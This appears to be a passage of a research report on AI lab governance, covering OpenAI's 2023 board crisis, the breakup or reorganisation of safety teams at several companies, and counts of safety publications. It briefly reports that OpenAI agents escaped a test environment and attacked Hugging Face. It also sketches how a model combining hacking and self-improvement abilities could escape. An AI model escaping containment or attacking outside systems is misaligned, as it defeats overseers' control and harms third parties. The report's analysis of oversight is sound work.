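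Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. Palazzolo reported at the time in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei, hoping to persuade him to replace Altman. The board was running out of candidates. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of the former directors' testimony, it had also approached Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Murati was no longer willing to serve as interim chief executive.

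The obstacles Anthropic raised are not known, but Microsoft's right to block a merger would have been an obvious one. Anthropic had recently taken money from Amazon and Google, two of Microsoft's main competitors. Within days, Nadella was objecting to candidates for OpenAI's board merely because they had ties to those companies, so he probably would not have approved a merger that gave Amazon and Google a stake in OpenAI's technology.

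The proposed merger with Anthropic is the closest any large AI lab has come to being taken over by a safety-focused competitor. A board with a public mission might well prefer such a partner to the highest bidder. But OpenAI's directors could not have promised Anthropic that the staff would stay, since they were threatening to leave because they wanted Altman back. Anthropic might have acquired a company with valuable models, few researchers and a computing contract with a hostile supplier.

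### The board gives way

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances.

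A strict reading of OpenAI's purpose supported Toner's argument, since the non-profit existed to benefit humanity, and that might sometimes mean closing a dangerous company. But the board's threat to let OpenAI fail was weak because its researchers would probably have moved to Microsoft, which had no such purpose, and could have continued the same work there.

The board still had the legal right to refuse Altman's return. The table compares its position with Microsoft's.

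| What a lab needs | OpenAI's board | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Could dismiss Altman | Could hire him |
| Staff | Could not make them stay | Could offer jobs and matching pay |
| Computing power | Relied on a contract with Microsoft | Already supplied it |
| Existing models | Controlled the company that owned them | Had a licence to use them |
| Merger partner | Could propose one | Could block the deal |

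On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire obtained a version of the messages that includes most of the candidates' names. Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and dropped Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

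Musk's lawyers argued that these messages showed Microsoft controlled a board it had no seat on. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that the board initially chose none of them. Microsoft clearly had influence, but the messages do not show that it could dictate the result. McCauley thought Nadella seemed to want the old leadership back, according to People Matters, but Nadella denied demanding it.

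Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024. Neither Microsoft nor the other investors would get a seat on the enlarged board, according to *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023). Microsoft instead had a non-voting observer until July 2024.

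Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reports. The board later added Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a safety background, he said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

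### Why the directors acted

Toner said in December 2023 that the board dismissed Altman over a lack of trust rather than AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Her later account makes that distinction less clear. In an interview described by Fortune (2024), she said the directors had concluded after years of experience that they could not believe what Altman told them. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Directors who meet only occasionally depend on the chief executive to tell them about tests and releases, so they cannot oversee safety if they don't trust him.

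Toner and McCauley gave the release of ChatGPT as one example, which they learned about from Twitter. Altman said ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about the release.

McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and that senior leaders had brought their own concerns to the board. She doubted that the non-profit could still supervise the business when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Murati had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. She testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

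Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification for it. Nadella called their handling "amateur city" and said they never gave him a specific explanation. Sutskever said the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process, and he admitted that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described in his memo.

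OpenAI's lawyers also suggested that Toner had been too close to Anthropic, pointing out that she had been associated with Open Philanthropy, as had Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Sutskever thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish the paper. Toner says Altman responded to it by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Her links to Anthropic are a reason to treat her view of the merger with some caution, but they do not explain why Murati and Sutskever complained about Altman.

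The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached this conclusion or assessed the safety complaints.

The complaints about Altman's honesty are plausible because Sutskever, Murati and McCauley all made them under oath. His defenders are more convincing when they criticize the board's methods, because the directors asked employees to accept a sudden decision without showing them the evidence, just as Microsoft was offering them jobs. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem, because its power to appoint directors would not stop researchers from leaving if they disagreed with the directors' decisions.

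### How a financial crisis would differ

OpenAI was not short of money in November 2023. Investors were ready to buy its shares at a high price, and the staff had a great deal to lose if the company collapsed. At a lab facing a distressed sale, employees' shares might already be worth very little. A buyer could hire its researchers for much less than $32 million each, and the researchers would have less reason to wait for their employer to recover.

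Employees of a lab that had run out of money might also be less united. OpenAI's employees had one simple demand, the return of Altman, and the board could grant it. No such decision could restore a lab without money. Its employees would probably leave in small groups as they received offers, starting with those competitors most wanted to hire.

Microsoft could move quickly partly because it already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models. A company without them would need time to find computing capacity and would have to build its own models or negotiate for the lab's. An existing cloud supplier is therefore the most likely company to attempt a similar takeover of a lab in financial trouble. It would also learn of the trouble early, through unpaid bills.

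OpenAI's safety staff could probably have had jobs at Microsoft, since the offer was open to any employee who left. That included the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep future AI systems under human control. But GeekWire's account of the exhibits doesn't describe whom the safety researchers would have reported to, how much computing power they would have received, or whether they could have delayed a release. The subsidiary's name doesn't clarify this, because "responsible AI" was already Microsoft's usual term for its work on AI ethics and safety.

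Microsoft wanted to keep the whole group away from its competitors, so it had a reason to offer everyone a job. A buyer with less money, or with fewer competitors for the same people, could choose not to make offers to the safety staff.

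## Safety teams reorganised without any takeover

OpenAI stayed independent after November 2023 but closed its Superalignment team six months later. Google, Microsoft and Meta have also broken up teams that studied the harms of their products, without any change of owner. These cases are the baseline for judging what happened at DeepMind, Twitter and xAI.

### Superalignment and its computing power

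In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20 units over four years. If it secured another 400 units in that time, the team would get only 4% of the total.

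The team probably received even less than this. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question.

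Superalignment lasted about ten months, so an even schedule would have given it roughly four of the 20 units. OpenAI could have delivered the rest later, but it closed the team, which left nobody with a clear claim to it. In August 2024 Altman described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That could be far more computing than OpenAI had offered Superalignment, but it could also cover work OpenAI had to do for its products anyway, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

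OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment team's members more deeply into its other research, but many people left. Of the ten people who contributed to a December 2023 post about the team's grants, excluding administrative and communications staff, Transformer found only three still at OpenAI five months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that those who remained were "increasingly marginalized".

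The boardroom crisis may have caused some of these departures. Kokotajlo said his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before it, but the removal of safety-minded directors "sealed the deal". Superalignment is therefore an example of a team that closed under the same owner, but in turbulent conditions.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for very powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI closed the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

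In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had said was meant to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values. The company confirmed that the team's members had moved to other roles, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Gizmodo reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

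In a larger change in July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Glaese now had to consider both how quickly OpenAI's research advanced and whether the results were safe to release.

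OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Altman had told employees to drop "side quests". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several top executives left within a month as the company tried to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. But OpenAI was not short of money. It had recently completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

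Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, reports that OpenAI later also split its robotics team between research and product groups, saying this would speed up progress. Some of the safety reorganisations may therefore have come from a general dislike of separate teams, not from hostility to safety. But OpenAI would probably notice if the new arrangement produced worse robots, because it would lose sales, whereas worse safety tests might go unnoticed until a model causes harm.

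### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. According to the report, as relayed in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the work among existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

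An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

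In both accounts, the work continues, separate leaders handle separate dangers, and Scandinaro has given up his post. He stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Neither account mentions anyone losing their job. They differ on whether the people doing the work still form a team.

That would matter most if a danger spanned several subjects. One group might find that a model can break into some computer systems, while another finds that it can do parts of AI research by itself. Each result might seem tolerable alone, but together they would raise the possibility that the model could escape and then improve itself. Jain could combine the findings if she had enough time and staff to look beyond the separate reports.

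Much of the arrangement also predated the dispute. In April 2025 OpenAI said that several teams already shared its preparedness work and that it had put all safety governance under an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The statement appears in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article about the departure of the team's second head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. Scandinaro held the job for about six months. Even if the team survived in August 2026, its leaders had not stayed long enough to build much influence.

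### Researchers dismissed by Google and OpenAI

Google's dispute with its ethics researchers began with a paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote it. In late 2020 managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

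In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The rest of the team stayed under a new head of responsible AI, Marian Croak. In May, Croak said Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. All three had been arguing for AI systems whose reasoning people could continue to monitor.

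OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described but gave no details. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the testing group. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

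Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. A company can have good reasons to protect its designs, and Anthropic also told its employees not to share model architectures with METR. But Wiblin points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that each researcher reported a different and rather weak reason, which made the explanations look like pretexts.

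Neither company had a new owner or needed to save money on these researchers' salaries. If OpenAI had been sold the previous month, many people would probably have blamed the buyer for the reorganisation.

### Cuts at Microsoft and Meta

Cost-cutting played a larger part at Microsoft. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. Microsoft eliminated the remaining team in March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company.

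Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. He also said the team's work would continue closer to the products. Former members thought this would leave a gap, because part of their job had been to turn general principles into advice designers could use.

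Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and its overall responsible AI staff grew. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked in this area, 129 of them full-time. By the end of that year it reported more than 400, over half full-time. Counting only closed teams would therefore show a loss of 30 people in a period when Microsoft probably added at least 70 full-time staff.

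Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, at the end of a year of large job cuts. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would help it prevent harm as it used AI more widely.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-established research lab. It spared a newer group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, the division's head, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster. Meta expected to spend about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year, so a lack of money does not explain the cuts. FAIR was not a safety team, but like safety teams it did work that might take years to become useful.

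### Teams that grew, and the difficulty of counting them

News coverage makes the overall record look worse than it is, because reporters cover the closure of a named team but usually not the hiring of 20 more researchers over a year. Some of the people who left OpenAI went to do safety work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic recruit. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team was also growing quickly at the time.

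Growth does not necessarily give a safety team more influence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. He said that its members constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

Few companies publish how many people they employ in safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, tried to estimate the number for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs would not give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

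The method could undercount safety staff because many researchers have vague titles, such as "member of technical staff", or no public profile. It could also overcount them because Glass.ai included temporary fellows and outsiders who report security flaws for rewards, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the figure of 119 for its own staff materially understated the true number.

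Some evidence supports their objection. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short secondary summary, gives about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. With 119 at Anthropic, that leaves only about 50 at Google DeepMind. Yet five months later the Wall Street Journal put one Google DeepMind responsibility team at about 90. Google may have hired quickly, but Glass.ai probably missed many people.

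Even an accurate count for one month would not show whether the teams were growing. The companies would have to publish figures regularly, using the same definition each time. Anthropic took a step towards this in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team had no similar check.

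### The cases side by side

The table includes FAIR for comparison, although FAIR was not a safety team. Most of the other teams could only advise on releases, so they had little formal authority to lose.

| Team | Date | Size | Company's reason | Cost pressure | Where staff went | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Ethical AI | 2020–21 | Two leaders dismissed | Resignation; breach of rules | None apparent | Most stayed | Moved to a new executive |
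| Microsoft, ethics and society | 2022–23 | About 30, then 7 | Work closer to products | Yes, company-wide layoffs | Mostly other teams; the last group was cut | Moved to product teams and a central office |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2023 | Unknown | Work closer to products | Yes, a year of layoffs | Product and infrastructure teams | Moved to product groups |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Unknown | Integration with research | None apparent | Other research teams; many left | Claim on computing power vanished |
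| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Followed its leader's exit | None apparent | Other teams | Separate advisory role vanished |
| Meta, FAIR and other AI groups | October 2025 | About 600 jobs cut | Faster decisions | Money moved to other AI work | Some found other jobs at Meta | Not a safety team |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Unknown | Routine reorganisation | Unclear | Other teams | Separate role vanished |
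| OpenAI, all safety teams | July 2026 | Unknown | Integration with research | Some, before share listing | Most stayed; head left | Moved under research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | Unknown | Integration; denies closure | Some, before share listing | Stayed under separate leaders | Moved to leaders for each subject |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 2023–24 | Almost doubled | Not applicable | None apparent | Growing | Unknown |
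| Anthropic, safety staff | 2024–26 | 119, a disputed estimate | Safety part of all key teams | None apparent | Gained people from OpenAI | Unknown |

### Does spreading safety staff make their work stronger?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta defended their reorganisations by saying that safety staff do more good when they work closely with the people building AI. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The argument is reasonable because a researcher who sees a model during training can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team might not see the model until a week before release.

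OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is the best evidence for this defence. In September 2026, after the summer's reorganisations, OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for cyber danger in its safety framework, which no earlier model had reached. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). OpenAI had still found a serious danger and acted on it after spreading out its preparedness work. But the Hugging Face attack had put the company under unusual pressure to be careful, and it's not clear that safety staff could have forced a delay over executives' opposition.

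Superalignment is the clearest case against dispersing a safety team. Its leaders had a public promise, a deadline and a share of computing power they could ask for. When OpenAI spread the remaining researchers among other teams, each would have had to compete for chips with the new team's other work. A manager could refuse several small requests without openly breaking a promise. Leike could complain that his team was short of computing power because the team still existed and its share could be counted.

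Safety staff spread across product teams may also find it harder to object. A researcher needs some courage to ask for a delay when the manager responsible for the launch also decides the researcher's pay. A central team can at least take the objection to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

Companies can combine these arrangements. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and resigned in October 2026, argued that leading labs should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" (quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). For an AI developer, this could mean safety staff in every product team plus a separate group that repeats the most important tests and reports to the board. Moving safety staff into product teams strengthens their work only if someone outside those teams can still overrule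 the teams' decisions.

OpenAI has already partly reversed course. Mądry left in May 2026 to concentrate on making AI more useful, but returned in October to work on safety with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. He said solving the safety problems of more capable AI had to become a central priority. A company that keeps its experts, or stays on good terms with them, can rebuild a team fairly quickly after an accident. This would have been harder for Twitter, which dismissed almost its whole ethics team in one day.

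### How much of the damage comes from takeovers

Companies have repeatedly closed safety teams, or placed them under executives who also run research or products, without any change of ownership. Google also moved its responsibility staff in August 2026. Such reorganisations seem to follow from competition and a wish for faster decisions, which affect companies whether or not they have been bought. This greatly weakens the claim that takeovers are the main reason safety teams lose their independence.

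The evidence is weaker against the claim that takeovers lead to sudden mass dismissals. Microsoft reduced its ethics team in two stages over about five months, and most of the original members moved to other jobs in the company. Unlike Twitter's ethics team, none of the safety teams in the table lost nearly everyone at once. But Twitter's debt and Musk's own views could explain that difference just as well as the change of owner could.

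The table also cannot show how often safety teams shrink, because most of the cases became known through press reports of closures. It includes no company that was running out of money and had no buyer. Google, Microsoft and Meta were very profitable, and OpenAI could easily raise more money, so all four were more like the well-funded rival in the earlier invented example than the struggling lab that found no buyer. A lab that could not pay its bills might well have made deeper cuts than any of them, even without a sale.

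Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the few companies rich enough to buy a large lab in a crisis. Each has broken up one of its own safety or ethics teams, so a team that survived an acquisition could still be broken up in a later reorganisation.

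## Counts of published safety research

Google DeepMind has belonged to a larger company since 2014 and still publishes a lot of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the LessWrong forum, covers papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. A lab can therefore keep publishing safety research under a large owner, although these totals don't measure how much Google held back.

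### What counts as a safety paper

The conference study used a language model to sort 55,794 papers by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as research on the safety of advanced AI. Fairness was a separate category, so most work like that of Twitter's ethics team would not have counted as safety research.

A lab's total also depends on how much its staff must contribute to a paper for it to count. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers. The other 65 include papers by mostly university teams with one Google DeepMind researcher.

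Most safety papers at these conferences now come from outside the specialist organisations. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the researchers could check had a link to a safety group, lab or funder on their list. If a merger stopped one lab from publishing, most of this research would continue. Losing a funder might do more damage, since 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

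Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that included bias, privacy and reliability. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "benchmarking", then had an OpenAI model check the matches. This left 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

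Credit for each paper was also divided among its authors, so a company with two of four authors was credited with half a paper. On this basis, safety and reliability papers made up 17% of the companies' generative AI papers (255 of 1,527) and 12% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). Google DeepMind published more of this research than any of the six universities.

Across all generative AI research, Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers from Google and DeepMind combined, 369 from Microsoft, 64 each from OpenAI and Meta, and 62 from Anthropic. But they included research blog posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, while relying on a database of academic papers for Google. Their count could therefore include a blog post from Anthropic but miss an equivalent one from Google.

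*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted far fewer papers, with 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. It included only technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. Each paper also had to appear on the website of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or have a first author from one of them.

The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the think tank IAPS, counted 61 papers. Faulty code had left out some relevant papers, and correcting it raised the total by almost a third. A reader on LessWrong also said that the automated list missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. If a takeover cut a lab's output by a third, the drop could be hard to distinguish from errors of this size.

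### The research that companies prefer to publish

The largest group in Delaney and colleagues' count, 31 of the 80 papers, was about training AI with human feedback. This research can make a chatbot safer, but it also makes the chatbot more helpful to customers. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, most of them from Anthropic. None of the 80 papers were mainly about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, or about dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

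Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to expand some kinds of work, such as deliberately building small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them. Strauss and colleagues found that companies similarly favored work on making and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation, compared with 6% at universities.

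This suggests that a buyer short of money would be most likely to keep safety research that improves its products. But the pattern is not specific to large parent companies, because both studies included OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the pattern also reflects where researchers publish. The conference study found only five papers on deliberately misbehaving models, but Anthropic has published some of its work on such models on a separate alignment blog.

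For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI and DeepMind. However, Finke had not searched Anthropic's alignment blog, and a reader later listed 15 posts that appeared only there. The apparent decline at Anthropic may partly reflect a change in where it published.

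### Papers per safety researcher

Dividing papers by staff should show whether researchers at an independent lab publish more than those inside a parent company. The table uses the conference totals and Glass.ai's disputed 2026 headcounts. Its last row adds the 90-person responsibility team that Google moved in 2026, assuming Glass.ai had missed the whole team.

| Lab | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Safety staff | Papers per person |
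| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 51 | 119 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 74 | About 200 | 0.4 |
| Google DeepMind, lower headcount | 107 | About 50 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind, higher headcount | 107 | About 140 | 0.8 |

Google DeepMind's safety researchers appear to publish two to five times as many papers per person as Anthropic's, but this result is very uncertain. If Google DeepMind had 250 safety staff, the difference would disappear. The table also divides several years of papers by the staff employed at one time, which could understate Anthropic's rate because the company has existed only since 2021.

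The number of papers per safety researcher can rise when a company cuts its safety team, because papers already under way keep appearing. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's safety team shrank from 30 people to 16. If a team of 30 published 15 papers a year, it would average half a paper per person, and the same output after such a cut would average almost one. A buyer that dismissed half of a lab's safety researchers could therefore appear, for a year or so, to have made the rest more productive.

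### Rules on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes passages describing a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

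One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and competitors built their products on it. A company that regrets giving away such an advantage has more reason to delay papers on how to build better models than papers on how to test them for dangers.

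But the reported restrictions did more than protect inventions. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the lab held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety research often produces such results. Finke also writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind report more difficulty getting permission to publish.

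Google DeepMind continued to publish safety research. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) came out the same month as the newspaper report. However, this paper is weak evidence about how Google treats unwelcome results, because a general plan for making AI safe is easier for a company to approve than evidence that its latest product is dangerous.

A delay in publication can look like a cut in research. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and starts holding half of them for six months. It would publish 90 papers in the first year instead of 120, then return to 120 in the second, even though it did the same amount of research in both years.

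Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that competition and the lab's new responsibility for Gemini contributed to the drop. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competing chatbots, so something else, perhaps incomplete records in the database, probably explains part of DeepMind's drop. The count covers all generative AI research, so safety papers may not have followed the same trend.

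OpenAI has faced similar complaints, though it has no parent company. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* attributes the claim to four anonymous people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, went to METR. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope.

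OpenAI has since published some unflattering results. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) describes a report in which the company found no correlation between firms' use of AI and their revenue per employee. The report also showed that use of OpenAI's products within businesses stopped growing for part of late 2025. This weakens the claim that OpenAI suppresses all bad news, but evidence of weak business benefits is different from evidence of job losses, which could lead governments to restrict AI.

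The complaints at both companies suggest that commercial pressure matters more than ownership, although an owner adds another set of products to protect. DeepMind's researchers could once criticise Google's chatbots from outside the product teams, but their own lab has built those chatbots since 2023.

### Transparency scores and system cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, including their training data, computing power and safety tests. It measures openness about models and how people use them, so a company could publish excellent safety papers and still score badly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. The company scores below come from AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while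 industry average drops*, except for xAI's, which comes from Wan and colleagues.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

Anthropic and Google lost almost the same number of points, which gives little support to the idea that a large parent makes a lab more secretive. The yearly changes are also unreliable, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic didn't prepare its own report in 2025, so its score may partly reflect how much its staff helped.

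Much safety evidence now appears in model cards or system cards, documents that describe how a company built and tested a model. Strauss and colleagues left these out of their count. A card can contain very little, or months of tests that would once have filled several papers. A count of papers also wouldn't show when a card is late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that OpenAI was also weeks late with the card for its Deep Research product.

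### Quality and secrecy

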